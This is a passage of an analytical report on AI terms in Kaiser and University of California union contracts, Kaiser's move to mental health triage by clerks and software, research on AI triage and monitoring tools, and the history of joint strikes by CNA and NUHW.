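NUHW's Southern California therapists ratified their contract in May 2025 after a 196-day strike, according to NUHW's *Kaiser Mental Health Professionals Vote to Ratify Four-Year Contract* (2025). The contract, NUHW's *Kaiser Psych-Social Chapter Collective Bargaining Agreement* (2026), runs from October 2024 to September 2028 and promises that AI "is not to replace but to assist" covered employees in caring for patients. Kaiser refused to make the same promise in Northern California because it wanted flexibility.

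This comes closer to job protection than anything in the Alliance's AI text, but its force depends on how an arbitrator reads it. NUHW has introduced the quotation in two ways. In March 2026, it wrote that "the intention" of new technologies is not to replace therapists, while its July fact sheet applied the same words to "the use" of new technologies. If the contract describes an intention, Kaiser could defend itself by showing that it meant to help therapists, even if some later lost work. A rule about use would let the arbitrator consider what the technology did.

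The sentence also protects employees but doesn't mention their tasks, so Kaiser could argue that software that takes over a therapist's screening calls has replaced nobody if the therapist still has a job. NUHW would reply that a tool can't be assisting therapists with work they no longer do. Both readings are reasonable, and an arbitrator would probably look at what the negotiators told each other when they agreed on the sentence.

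Union contracts usually let a union take a dispute over any term to arbitration, and courts presume that an arbitration clause covers a dispute unless the contract clearly excludes it. NUHW could therefore probably get a ruling from an arbitrator. But the sentence doesn't require Kaiser to give notice, consult anyone or train staff.

### CNA's clause at the University of California

CNA negotiated its own AI terms with the University of California in November 2025, four months before the sympathy strike, in a contract covering more than 25,000 nurses. CNA's *Tentative Agreement Reached* summarizes the technology clause in one sentence, which says nurses will have "a central role in selecting, designing, and validating new technology", including AI.

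The clause lets nurses help select AI products, a role that Kaiser's managers had been reluctant to promise. Nurses can therefore object before the employer has paid for a product. "Validating" a tool presumably means checking that it works, so the clause also partly meets CNA's demand for proof before anyone uses AI on patients. But nurses' central role doesn't include a veto, so if they opposed a product that the university's managers wanted, the managers would probably still decide.

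The summary includes no promise that AI won't replace nurses. Job security comes from other parts of the contract, including limits on subcontracting. CNA told members that it had strengthened the arbitration process, and the union could probably use that process if the university bought a tool without involving nurses at all. It would be harder to win a dispute over whether nurses' role had been "central" enough.

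The table compares the AI terms themselves. UNAC/UHCP's contracts share the Alliance's terms.

| | Alliance and UNAC/UHCP | NUHW, Southern California | CNA, University of California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | For AI that monitors staff | None | Implied by nurses' role in selection |
| Consultation | Through the task force and unit teams | None | "Central role" for nurses |
| Joint committee | Five union and five management members | None | None named |
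| Training | Task force recommends it | None | None |
| Job security | Refers to the 1999 pact | AI "is not to replace but to assist" | None |
| Clinician's right to override | "Ability to intervene, as appropriate" | None | None |
| Who decides in a disagreement | Kaiser | Kaiser, unless an arbitrator overrules it | The university, unless an arbitrator overrules it |
| Arbitration | Likely only for notice of monitoring | Probably | Probably, at least if nurses had no role |

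### One questionnaire under each contract

Suppose an employer replaces the first screening call with an automated questionnaire, so new patients no longer speak to a nurse or therapist before the software books their appointment. The employer lays nobody off at first and moves the staff who took the calls to other duties.

Under the Alliance agreement, the task force would discuss the questionnaire if Kaiser planned it for several regions. Union members could call in experts and recommend a trial or a way for patients to reach a clinician by phone. If Kaiser launched it in Northern California alone, the task force would discuss it only if both sides agreed. The agreement would still preserve the local union's right to seek bargaining over the effects on its members. The duty to give notice of staff monitoring wouldn't apply, because the questionnaire assesses patients.

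The union could also argue that a questionnaire with no clinician behind it lacks the "human evaluation" in the agreement. Kaiser would answer that a clinician sees the patient at the appointment, and that "as appropriate" lets managers decide when a human needs to step in. Even if the union had the better argument, it might not be able to take the dispute to an arbitrator, and Kaiser could then go ahead with the questionnaire. If Kaiser later eliminated the screening positions, the 1999 pact would give those workers at least a year of protected income and help finding another job.

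A UNAC/UHCP nurse would have the same rights, and could also rely on seniority in a layoff or when applying for another position.

In Southern California, NUHW could file a grievance as soon as the questionnaire went live, without waiting for a committee. The union would argue that software had replaced therapists in work they used to do. Kaiser would respond that every therapist still had a job and that patients' answers to the questionnaire help therapists prepare for appointments. The union's case would be stronger if Kaiser then left vacancies unfilled or began layoffs. If NUHW won, the arbitrator could order Kaiser to give the calls back to therapists.

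At the University of California, CNA would first ask who had chosen and tested the questionnaire. If no nurses had taken part, the union would have a good claim that the university had broken the contract, and an arbitrator might order it to repeat the selection with nurses involved. If nurses had helped test it and managers had overruled their objections, the claim would be much weaker, and the university could keep the questionnaire even though nurses had lost the work of taking the calls.

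### What a binding limit looks like

The Northern California therapists' contract that expired in 2025 had firmer wording. According to NUHW, it stated that Kaiser's use of outside therapists to meet deadlines for care "will NOT result in the elimination" of its own clinicians. An arbitrator could apply that sentence without determining what Kaiser intended. The union would have to prove two facts, that Kaiser had eliminated a clinician's job and that outsourcing was the reason, though the second could be hard to prove.

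The sentence covers outside therapists, not software. A similar limit on AI could bar Kaiser from eliminating any clinician's job as a result of using AI. That would protect therapists' jobs, but Kaiser could still use the questionnaire if it found other work for the people who used to take the calls. To keep the calls, the contract would have to require a licensed clinician to speak with each new patient before Kaiser decides how soon the patient needs an appointment. An arbitrator could use Kaiser's call records to check compliance.

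Kaiser would have good reason to resist the second limit, which would ban the questionnaire even if a careful trial showed that the software spotted urgent cases more reliably than a phone call did. The two sides could reduce that problem by letting a joint committee approve exceptions after a trial. The committee would then have real power, because Kaiser would need its consent.

NUHW reported that during the northern talks Kaiser wanted to replace the outsourcing promise with wording under which outside providers may "result in the elimination" of its therapists, and that it wanted "sole discretion" over its models of care. If the therapists had accepted the "sole discretion" term along with the Southern California sentence, Kaiser could have argued that a new screening system was a change to its model of care and therefore its decision alone.

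## What the evidence shows about care and jobs

Kaiser has moved the first step of mental health screening from licensed clinicians to clerks and software. NUHW's complaints to the state document that change well, and Kaiser mainly disputes whether the new first step counts as triage. The evidence that patients are worse off is weaker and comes mostly from therapists' accounts. At least one team of triage clinicians has shrunk sharply, but neither union appears to have named a therapist or nurse whom Kaiser laid off because of AI.

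### Scripts, fixed rules and machine learning

People on both sides use "AI" loosely for three ways of screening patients, which fail for different reasons.

In a scripted call, a person reads out set questions and follows written instructions for each answer. A clerk might transfer a caller who reports suicidal thoughts and book a routine appointment for one who doesn't. Whoever wrote the script decided this in advance, so a badly worded question will miss the same kind of patient every time.

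A fixed-rule questionnaire works the same way without the clerk. Software adds up points and compares the total with thresholds that somebody chose. The PHQ-9 for depression and the GAD-7 for anxiety, both standard questionnaires, are scored this way. Each answer is worth from 0 ("not at all") to 3 points ("nearly every day"), and a PHQ-9 total of 9 counts as mild depression and 10 as moderate. Anyone with the rule can check the result on paper.

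Developers train a machine-learning model on past examples, such as the records of patients who did and didn't end up in the hospital, instead of writing out its rules. The model uses patterns in those examples to make predictions. It may pick up combinations of symptoms that a simple score would miss, but its mistakes are harder to foresee. Chatbots are also machine-learning models, and the same patient may get different advice by wording a question differently.

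The scripts in NUHW's 2025 complaint are good evidence that Kaiser uses scripted calls. The adult versions cover thoughts of hurting oneself or others, anxiety and depression, and one includes a question about hearing voices. Software also plays some part in the calls. Romeo (2026) reported in *Mental health workers say algorithmic triage is hurting patients* that NUHW had quoted Kaiser materials describing "built-in logic and algorithm" that identifies a patient's distress before agents schedule care. That description fits a branching on-screen script and doesn't imply machine learning.

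Kaiser also uses an automated questionnaire, the e-visit, which probably follows a fixed rule. No public evidence shows that Kaiser uses machine learning in its mental health triage, though it does in hospital alerts and AI scribes.

### Four runs through the questionnaire

The main evidence in NUHW's July 2026 complaint is a set of screenshots from the e-visit for anxiety and depression. Users completed it four times between April 23 and June 8, giving answers of different severity each time.

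| Severity | Depression score | Anxiety score | What the e-visit offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 1 | 1 | Stress management support, self-care apps and classes, or contacting the local clinic |
| Mild | 7 | 7 | Virtual therapy with Meru Health, an outside company |
| Moderate | 14 | 13 | Virtual therapy with Meru Health |
| Severe | 24 | 21 | Virtual therapy with Two Chairs, another outside company, or therapy at Kaiser |

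According to NUHW, timestamps on the screenshots show that each recommendation appeared within seconds. That is strong evidence that no clinician read the answers first, though one could have read them afterwards. Kaiser also tells patients on the introductory page that "treatment decisions are based on your answers". This is hard to reconcile with its statement that the tool makes no clinical decisions, unless Kaiser means only that the tool doesn't make final decisions.

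The screenshots show why KTVU counted only four questions. The full questionnaire has fifteen, but only four are on the first page, and the user with minimal symptoms never got past that page.

Eight of the fifteen questions come from the PHQ-9. The e-visit omits the ninth, on thoughts of death or self-harm. NUHW objects that Kaiser altered a validated test, but researchers have also validated the eight-question version as a measure of depression severity. Leaving out the suicide question is the more serious problem. The "severe" user had the highest possible score on both scales, but the e-visit did not include a question about suicide or tell the user how soon to see someone.

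Kaiser relies on its introductory page to redirect these patients. The page limits the e-visit to non-urgent concerns, directs emergencies to 911 or a hospital, and tells anyone with thoughts of self-harm to call their clinic. Patients who skim the page, or don't think it applies to them, would not be asked about their risk and would have to decide on their own to call the number on later screens. Carolyn Staehle, the San Francisco therapist, said in Jacobin's *Mental Health Workers Fight for AI Protections in California* that Kaiser's questionnaires assess whether patients may be a threat to themselves, but the later screenshots suggest that the e-visit questionnaire does not.

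NUHW also criticizes the use of thresholds, because patients with nearly identical symptoms can fall on opposite sides of one. That is true in general, but users with mild and moderate symptoms got the same offer, so the difference between scores of 9 and 10 probably doesn't matter here. The cutoffs for minimal and severe symptoms could matter more.

Some claims in the complaint go beyond what the screenshots show. NUHW says the user with minimal symptoms "was denied therapy", although the e-visit also suggested contacting the local clinic. The user with moderate symptoms is a better example for the union, because that user's only choices were an outside company's virtual program or not booking at all. The complaint does not describe any patient harmed by the e-visit.

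Four runs also can't establish how the software works, since a machine-learning model could have produced the same four recommendations. Kaiser could show how it works by publishing the scoring rule, or the state could require Kaiser to provide a copy. Without the rule, testers could still learn more by changing one answer at a time and recording when the recommendation changes.

### The state laws NUHW invokes

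California requires health plans to provide telephone triage at all hours. State law defines triage as an assessment in which a physician, registered nurse or other qualified professional communicates with a patient to determine how urgently the patient needs care. Unlicensed staff may not use a patient's answers to decide when the patient needs to be seen.

Kaiser denies that its phone clerks triage callers. A spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that they "do not conduct any assessments" or make clinical determinations. But when a caller answers no to the question about self-harm and the clerk books an appointment ten days away, someone has decided that the caller can wait. Kaiser could argue that the clinicians behind the script made that decision, but this would be a stretch, because the clerk still uses the caller's answer to choose the appointment. Robin Feldman, a law professor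 at UC Law San Francisco, told Romeo that state law requires a licensed professional to decide what level of care a patient needs.

Kaiser has a better defense of the e-visit, which it calls "an additional path" to care. A health plan that provides lawful triage by phone could presumably also offer an online form. That defense depends on the phone triage being lawful, so the outcome of NUHW's 2025 complaint about clerks could affect its 2026 complaint about software.

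Another state law bars a health plan from letting an "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" replace a provider's decisions, or deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Because the law covers ordinary algorithms, NUHW does not have to prove that the e-visit uses AI.

NUHW must show that the e-visit performs utilization review or management, the process by which an insurer decides whether care is medically necessary. The union argues that the software controls access to covered therapy because patients need a referral from Kaiser to get it. Kaiser says the tool does not determine medical necessity. The law's opening provision helps Kaiser because it describes reviews of requests from providers, while patients fill out the e-visit themselves. A later provision refers more broadly to "requests for covered health care services", which helps the union.

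NUHW also points out that state law requires health plans to use specified tools that consider several aspects of a patient's situation when choosing the patient's level of mental health care. A symptom score alone would not meet that standard. Whether the rule applies probably also depends on whether the e-visit decides on care or only suggests a next step.

The Department of Managed Health Care is investigating a union's complaint against a health plan over algorithms or AI in behavioral care. The department told CalMatters that no union had filed such a complaint before. In March, a spokesperson had also confirmed an investigation of NUHW's complaint about who first assesses patients (KQED, 2026). Neither investigation appears to have produced a public ruling.

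NUHW says the department had already cited Kaiser in February 2025 for "this precise violation", the lack of suicide screening in the e-visit. But in the passage NUHW quotes, the department faults Kaiser's oversight of suicide screening generally and does not mention the e-visit. The union had been more careful when it filed a similar complaint about Southern California, acknowledging in a press release, National Union of Healthcare Workers' *Therapists say system routinely results in patients at risk of suicide not* (2025), that the state had not directly cited Kaiser for using clerks and algorithms.

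San Francisco's supervisors have since sided with the union, adopting a resolution that urges Kaiser to limit AI in mental health care (Gokhale, 2026, *San Francisco supervisors call on Kaiser to limit use of AI*). They have no authority to decide whether Kaiser broke the state's health plan laws.

### Whether patients are worse off

In the most serious case NUHW has documented, a new patient called Kaiser about a week after attempting suicide with pills. Following a script, the clerk asked about thoughts of self-harm "currently or in the last 5 days". The patient said no, and the clerk booked a routine intake appointment more than a week away. Within minutes of starting that appointment, in March 2025, the therapist placed the patient on an involuntary psychiatric hold, and an ambulance took the patient to the hospital.

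The case shows that the script was dangerous. It is weaker evidence on whether a clerk can screen patients safely, because a question about recent suicide attempts might have identified this patient's risk whoever asked it. NUHW argues that a licensed therapist would have asked more questions and noticed warning signs in the patient's voice or manner. That seems likely in many cases, although some patients hide suicidal thoughts from therapists too.

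Therapists reported more than 70 examples of bad outcomes between January and July 2025. Some involved high-risk patients, while others involved delays or callers who told a clerk about past trauma because they thought the clerk was a therapist. The union calls the examples a snapshot of a daily problem.

NUHW's count of 70 errors in 28 weeks is hard to interpret without the total number of calls. The union says the system handles thousands of patients a week. At 2,000 a week, clerks would have screened about 56,000 people, and 70 errors would be one in 800. If therapists reported only one error in 50, the rate would be one in 16. The count is compatible with both rates, though the first might be better than the old system's and the second would be alarming.

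Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a therapist, told CalMatters that her new patients' symptoms had become significantly more severe, and she blamed faulty screening. Leemore Federman, a therapist in San Leandro, told KQED that some very ill patients had waited a month.

Kaiser's own therapists would probably see sicker patients on average than before even if the screening worked perfectly, because Kaiser sends many patients with mild or moderate symptoms to outside companies. A better measure of screening errors is the number of patients who needed an urgent appointment and got a routine one. Federman's account is more direct evidence of such errors, though it doesn't show how common they are.

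The same problem affects what triage clinicians see. Harimandir Khalsa, who works at Walnut Creek, told Romeo that up to a third of her nearly two dozen daily calls were with patients who had struggled to get appropriate care. Clerks now handle many of the simple calls, so the calls that reach Khalsa are more likely to involve care that has gone wrong. But Khalsa also said the new system had missed self-harm and a past suicide attempt, and the change in her mix of calls can't explain those misses.

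Melissa Stevens, a psychologist in a chronic-pain program, said that some patients she refers for psychiatric care never hear from Kaiser or end up in group classes, and that she has to phone a person to fix it. Stevens attributes this to an AI-powered triage system, but a lost referral could also result from a clerical error.

Kaiser is unusually well placed to find out whether the change hurt patients, because it keeps records of both the first call and the care that followed. It could compare similar patients who called before and after January 2024, counting how many in each group got a routine appointment and then needed emergency psychiatric care within 30 days. The comparison would also need to include patients who gave up and never came in. An outside researcher should do the analysis, since Kaiser and the union both have a stake in the result.

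### Studies of AI triage

The nurses' fear that AI will miss emergencies has some support from a study of ChatGPT Health, an OpenAI chatbot that gives health advice to the public. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published the study in *Nature Medicine* on February 23, 2026. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) called the study the first independent safety evaluation of the chatbot.

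The researchers wrote 60 patient scenarios covering 21 areas of medicine and presented each one to ChatGPT Health under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 responses. Three physicians independently judged how urgent each case was. According to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52% of true emergencies and overestimated the urgency of 65% of non-urgent cases, but did well with the cases in between.

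The unions' criticism fits only half of that result. The chatbot played down some symptoms, but it also sent many people with minor problems to care they didn't need. At Kaiser, such mistakes would fill urgent appointments with patients who could have waited.

The missed emergencies tended to be the less obvious ones. Lead author Ashwin Ramaswamy told Digital Health (*ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*) that the chatbot handled strokes and severe allergic reactions well. But it told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to get checked within 24 to 48 hours. NDTV (2026) reported that the chatbot's crisis alerts also appeared inconsistently in scenarios about suicidal thoughts, the finding closest to the therapists' dispute.

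The study has little direct bearing on Kaiser, which isn't known to use ChatGPT Health for triage. The physicians supplied the correct answers, and the published summaries give no error rate for nurses or clerks judging the same written cases, so the chatbot could be worse than a nurse but better than a clerk with a poor script. The 960 responses came from only 60 scenarios, so they are less informative than responses about 960 different patients.

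The results also come from a product that had launched less than seven weeks before they were published. AI models have improved a great deal since then, and current ones could have much lower error rates. A useful test for Kaiser would compare a current model, the e-visit, clerks with scripts and licensed triage clinicians on the same cases.

Healthcare Brew (2026) also mentioned an earlier British study, in which general-purpose chatbots triaged users incorrectly most of the time. OpenAI said in a news release that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". Girish Nadkarni, the Mount Sinai study's senior author, still saw a need for such tools because many people have trouble getting care.

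A closer comparison is Rogers Behavioral Health, a Wisconsin provider that announced in late 2024 that it would use software from Limbic, the patient-intake company whose tools Kaiser was evaluating in March 2026. Erin Quinlan, a behavioral specialist at Rogers, told Romeo about a patient at severe risk of suicide who needed inpatient care but was placed in the least intensive program in Quinlan's building. Quinlan estimated that at least one person in a typical group of eight or more did not belong in it.

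Rogers said that only licensed clinicians decide where to place patients, so a person may have made the errors Quinlan noticed. There are no published figures for misplacements before and after Rogers adopted the software. NUHW and CNA help fund Capital & Main, which published Romeo's article and disclosed the funding in it. In April 2026, therapists at another Rogers site voted 54 to 4 to join NUHW.

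### AI scribes and early-warning alerts

Better research exists on the AI tools that Kaiser is known to use, some of it by Kaiser's own staff. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, Tierney and colleagues (2025), of Kaiser's Northern California medical group, reported on more than 7,000 doctors who had used scribes in about 2.6 million visits. They estimated that the doctors had saved 15,791 hours of documentation, or only about 22 seconds per visit.

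*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025) describes a randomized trial at UCLA that assigned 238 doctors to one of two scribes or to neither for two months. Doctors with Nabla's scribe spent 9.5% less time writing notes than doctors without a scribe, while Microsoft's scribe made no clear difference. Surveys suggested modest improvements in burnout with both. Doctors also reported that the scribes' notes occasionally contained clinically significant inaccuracies.

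Time savings this small would not let an employer replace many clinicians. They also make it harder for Kaiser to argue that scribes will free up many more appointments. Neither study tested the therapists' main concern, that patients will say less when software is recording them. A trial could test this by assigning consenting patients to recorded or unrecorded therapy sessions and comparing what they tell the therapist with what they disclose on a private questionnaire.

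The evidence is most favorable for Advance Alert, Kaiser's hospital early-warning system. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar et al., 2020), written mostly by Kaiser researchers, compared patients who triggered an alert with similar patients at hospitals that did not yet have the system. This was possible because Kaiser introduced it at 19 hospitals at different times. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the study found that deaths within 30 days were 16% lower with the system.

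The hospitals did not adopt the system at random, so other improvements in care could account for some of the difference. The study also tested the software together with the nurses who reviewed its alerts, so its results can't support using the software without them. Still, the study is much stronger evidence than anything either union has offered about harm from alerts.

Other alert systems have done worse. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) tested a sepsis alert sold by Epic, the records company, at the University of Michigan's hospital. The alert missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while flagging 18% of all hospitalized patients. That fits the nurses' complaint about false alarms and missed patients. The difference between the two systems'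 results is a good reason to test each tool separately.

### Monitoring in the call centers

No published study measures how monitoring has affected Kaiser's advice nurses or their patients. Research on other call centers makes the nurses' accounts of stress more believable. The Markup described a 2023 survey of call centers in four countries by Virginia Doellgast of Cornell University and Sean O'Brady of McMaster University. Workers whose employers used AI to manage or monitor them had less time between calls and were more likely to feel emotionally drained. Nearly half of respondents said AI tools made their jobs more stressful.

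A survey like this can't show that the software caused the strain, because employers that already push their staff hard may be more likely to buy monitoring tools. Most call-center workers also aren't nurses. Doellgast argued that the risks are greater in health care, where stress and burnout can lead to mistakes that hurt patients.

Kaiser has faced criticism over call times before. In 2002 the public learned that Kaiser had paid non-nurse call-center workers bonuses for keeping calls short. The nurses The Markup interviewed said they had not encountered such bonuses.

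As with triage, Kaiser could study the effect on patients from its own records. It could suspend the monitoring at some randomly chosen call centers for a few months, then compare how often callers to those centers and to the others needed emergency care within a week. Comparing short calls with long ones would be misleading because sicker patients tend to need longer calls. Kaiser could also release the 2024 empathy software's ratings alongside experienced nurses' ratings of the same calls, and check whether the software rated nurses with different accents differently.

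### What headcounts can show about jobs

Kaiser responds to fears about jobs by pointing to its total workforce, and told KQED that it was "growing our workforce, not shrinking it". The therapists point to triage, where the team at Walnut Creek has gone from nine clinicians to three. Both claims can be true, because Kaiser's total workforce can grow while its triage teams shrink.

| | Before | After |
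|---|---|---|
| Licensed clinicians | 100 | 125 |
| Clinicians doing triage | 20 | 5 |
| Clinicians giving therapy | 80 | 120 |
| Clinicians laid off | 0 | 0 |

In this example, clerks and software have replaced three-quarters of the clinicians' triage posts, yet Kaiser has 25% more clinicians and has laid off nobody. Its figures on growth and layoffs would be the same whether or not this replacement had happened. Layoff counts can also overstate AI's effect, since neither side blamed AI for the San Rafael cuts.

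The change could give patients more therapy. Suppose 1,000 new patients call each week and licensed clinicians spend 12 minutes triaging each call, or 200 hours in total. If clerks took over 800 of the calls, they would free up 160 hours, about the working week of four clinicians. Suppose also that every patient a clerk sends to the wrong place wastes an hour-long appointment. The gain would disappear only if clerks misdirected 160 more patients than clinicians would have, an extra one in five of the calls they handled.

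Kaiser therefore has a plausible reason to move triage away from therapists even if clerks make more mistakes. But hours are a poor measure of the harm from those mistakes, because a clerk could miss a suicide risk. Errors also create work for clinicians. Khalsa and Marcucci-Morris told Romeo that they now spend more time on "service recovery", or regaining the trust of patients whom Kaiser has sent to the wrong place.

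The Walnut Creek figures don't show how much licensed triage Kaiser has cut overall, because some of the six lost posts may have moved to its regional triage center, whose licensed therapists work remotely. The figures also don't show what replaced the other posts. Lower-paid clerks answer the phones, so some of the clinicians' work went to them.

Outside contractors may be a bigger threat to therapists' jobs than AI therapy, at least for now. Adam Horwitz, a University of Michigan psychologist who studies digital mental health tools, told KQED that health care companies had so far used AI mostly for administrative work. But administrative software can also determine who treats patients. In NUHW's tests, the e-visit offered the mild and moderate users only Meru Health, whose 12-week program includes up to four video sessions with a licensed therapist. If many patients accept that offer, Kaiser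 could need fewer of its own therapists even if it doesn't use AI to treat anyone.

Measuring displacement would require Kaiser to publish the hours that licensed staff spend on triage and therapy each month, going back to 2023 and including the regional center. It would also have to report vacancies, reassignments and the number of patients it sends to each outside company. If licensed triage hours fell while therapy hours per patient rose, Kaiser would have replaced a task and put the time into care. If both fell while outside referrals grew, the therapists' fears about their jobs would be well founded, even with no layoffs.

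## What the joint action showed about unions acting together

Kaiser has little reason to publish such figures, or to promise in writing that therapists won't lose their jobs to AI, unless a union can pressure it. On March 18 two unions tried to apply that pressure together, and supporters of strikes disagree about what the unions achieved.

Those hopeful about joint action point to its size. Kaiser could treat 2,400 therapists as a small group with an unusual demand, but CNA called out nearly ten times as many nurses and said AI worried them too. That made a dispute over one department's contract look like one across Kaiser's Northern California system. Skeptics see the strike as a one-day gesture. The nurses went back to work on Thursday under a contract with more than five months to run, the therapists went back to talks, and each union kept bargaining alone.

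### The socialist critics and the unions' reply

WSWS, the socialist news site, was the harshest skeptic. It accused union leaders of isolating groups of Kaiser workers from one another. Its main example was that NUHW had recently kept its members at work without a contract while 31,000 UNAC/UHCP members were on strike. WSWS wrote that Kaiser's unions have a long history of one-day strikes, often with rallies featuring Democratic politicians, and that these strikes aim to demoralize workers who want a real fight. It wanted all the unions to strike together indefinitely, which it expected to shut down Kaiser in Northern California.

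Neither union appears to have answered WSWS directly. In National Nurses United's strike announcement, Dolores Trujillo of CNA's board said the unions were striking together to show Kaiser that health care workers "stand united on having a voice to speak up". NUHW members had made a more specific argument years earlier. Jim Clifford, a Kaiser therapist, warned in Labor Notes' *21,000 Strike Giant California Hospital Chains* (2011) that his union was only "the first target" and that the others would be next if they didn't help. If Clifford was right, nurses who strike for the therapists' AI clause are also protecting themselves.

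The unions also have a legal answer, though it works better for CNA than for NUHW. CNA's contract was in force, so the nurses could at most strike in sympathy, not for AI terms of their own. Each extra day would also have raised the damages CNA risked if an arbitrator decided that its contract barred sympathy strikes. A no-strike clause generally lapses when the contract expires, so from October 2025 NUHW's therapists could have struck for as long as they liked after giving notice.

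Neither CNA nor NUHW belongs to the Labor Management Partnership, so the part of the WSWS argument that blames cooperation with management through the partnership doesn't apply to them. The one-day strike also cost nurses who missed a 12-hour shift more than $1,200 each, at the rate Kaiser quotes for a typical staff nurse.

### Earlier sympathy strikes at Kaiser

CNA and NUHW had struck together at Kaiser several times before, so both views can be compared with those earlier strikes. Most of the figures below come from unions or sympathetic reporters and may include workers who were called out on strike but did not stay off work.

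| Date | Primary strike | Sympathy strikes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2011 | 4,000 NUHW members, three days | 17,000 CNA nurses, one day |
| January 2012 | 4,000 NUHW members, one day | 17,000 CNA nurses and 650 Local 39 engineers, one day |
| December 2018 | 4,000 NUHW members, five days | CNA and Local 39, with notice for the same five days |
| November 2021 | 700 Local 39 engineers, about three months | More than 40,000 workers on one day; about 20,000 CNA and NUHW members the next |
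| March 2026 | 2,400 NUHW members, one day | 23,000 CNA nurses and Local 39, one day |

In 2011 Kaiser wanted to cut health and retirement benefits, and NUHW's members also complained of short staffing. Kaiser stayed open during the strike by using nurse managers and replacements. According to Labor Notes, Kaiser and Sutter Health, another hospital chain that CNA struck that week, brought in so many people that they exceeded staffing levels they routinely ignored at other times. A one-day sympathy strike can therefore be expensive for an employer even if no hospital closes. WSWS (2018) put the number of nurses in the 2011 strike at 23,000, which probably includes the 6,000 who, according to In These Times' *The Big One is Coming*, struck Sutter and Children's Hospital Oakland separately.

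Kaiser then took CNA to arbitration over its no-strike clause, but the nurses struck again on January 31, 2012. SEIU-UHW, the largest union at Kaiser, told its members to work during both strikes. Early's *Three Kaiser Unions Walk Out Again in California While SEIU Stays Put* quoted an SEIU-UHW steward telling colleagues that "this is not our fight". Some estimates suggested that hundreds of SEIU-UHW members stayed off work anyway.

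NUHW's members were most clearly defending their defined-benefit pensions, which pay retirees a set income for life. One of their negotiators told Early that Kaiser was demanding an end to these pensions. The joint strikes may have delayed the loss by a few years, but they did not prevent it. NUHW wrote in 2025 that Kaiser had taken the pensions away from its Southern California mental health workers a decade earlier.

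Unions could also put pressure on Kaiser without large numbers of workers. In November 2011 NUHW published a report, based on information from Kaiser therapists, that accused the company of breaking state rules on timely care. State regulators later fined Kaiser, as WSWS noted.

The nurses made a bigger commitment in December 2018 than in 2026. CNA gave notice for all five days of NUHW's strike, and The Militant's *Mental health clinicians strike across California* (2018) reported nurses striking in sympathy in Oakland and at many other sites. NUHW (2018) counted 787 television news reports on the strike. Yet a year later NUHW was still fighting for a contract and called another five-day strike. NUHW's *Kaiser mental health workers hold 5-day statewide strike* (2019) reports that Local 39 struck in sympathy, but CNA may not have joined that time.

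The 2021 engineers' strike is the strongest evidence that numbers don't decide these disputes. Local 39's members had been out for two months when other unions joined them. SEIU-UHW's *Thousands of Kaiser Employees to Sympathy Strike* (2021) announced that more than 40,000 workers from three unions were prepared to walk out on November 18. CNA and NUHW followed on November 19 with what WSWS (2021) estimated were roughly 20,000 nurses and mental health staff. People's World's *Nurses, mental health therapists and other Kaiser Permanente health workers strike* puts the total at over 60,000, or more than 80 sympathy strikers for every engineer. SEIU-UHW had also reversed its position from a decade before.

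According to WSWS, the engineers nevertheless returned to work after about 90 days without winning anything, and worked for more than a year without a contract. WSWS is hostile to the union leaders and may have left out smaller gains. But if its account is broadly right, two days of mass support did not make up for the engineers' weak position during the rest of the strike.

Longer strikes by NUHW alone have a better record. Its therapists won more time for work outside appointments after ten weeks on strike in 2022. Therapists in Southern California struck for more than six months and won five guaranteed hours a week for such work, along with the sentence saying AI is to assist them. Adriana Webb, a social worker on the bargaining committee there, said "we didn't win everything". These results support WSWS's belief in longer strikes more than its belief in wider ones. The therapists also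 lost months of pay, which may explain why NUHW chose a single day in 2026.

### The affiliation and why it ended

CNA and NUHW once tried a much closer alliance. In January 2009 the national leaders of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) took over their California health care branch, SEIU-UHW, and its ousted leaders founded NUHW. CNA, then a bitter rival of SEIU, gave the new union $2 million in loans or grants. Two months later CNA made peace with SEIU and promised to cut off that money, according to Labor Notes' *Together Again*.

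The truce expired at the end of 2012. In January 2013 CNA and NUHW announced that they would affiliate but remain separate unions. Sal Rosselli, then NUHW's president, said they would "act like one union" when organizing and when fighting employers such as Kaiser. CNA expected to help pay for more NUHW organizers. The most immediate goal was to replace SEIU-UHW as the representative of 43,000 Kaiser workers, but SEIU-UHW continued to represent them.

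The affiliation between CNA and NUHW did not lead to joint contract settlements either. In January 2015 CNA reached its own deal with Kaiser for 18,000 nurses, with raises of 14% over three years. According to WSWS, NUHW's 2,600 mental health workers were on strike at the time, and the raises did not apply to them. CNA had every right to settle for its own members, but the deal meant Kaiser no longer had to fear a nurses' strike while it dealt with the mental health workers.

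The two unions gave different reasons for the break. NUHW (2015) told its members that around the end of 2014 CNA's staff leaders had demanded that NUHW either leave or let a small union within CNA take it over. It quoted a CNA official saying that CNA would not affiliate "with a union that we can't control". CNA called the relationship "hopelessly dysfunctional", according to California Healthline's *California Nurses Association Looks To End Affiliation*.

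*2 healthcare unions dissolve affiliation after disagreements*, in Becker's Hospital Review, traces the split between CNA and NUHW to a dispute with SEIU. In March 2015 NUHW petitioned to replace SEIU at a hospital in Chico. SEIU's president then filed a complaint against CNA under an agreement that bars unions from taking each other's members. Becker's reports that this led CNA to seek a separation, but by NUHW's account CNA had issued its ultimatum months earlier. The petition may have worsened a relationship that was already failing.

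The unions separated in early 2016, after about 93% of NUHW's members approved the terms and CNA forgave $7.2 million in loans. Less than three years later, CNA was again striking in sympathy with NUHW. Sympathy strikes have proved easier to sustain than the affiliation, probably because each union can decide whether to join each strike. Neither has to share money, take on the other's enemies or refuse its own deal with Kaiser.

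### What was new in 2026

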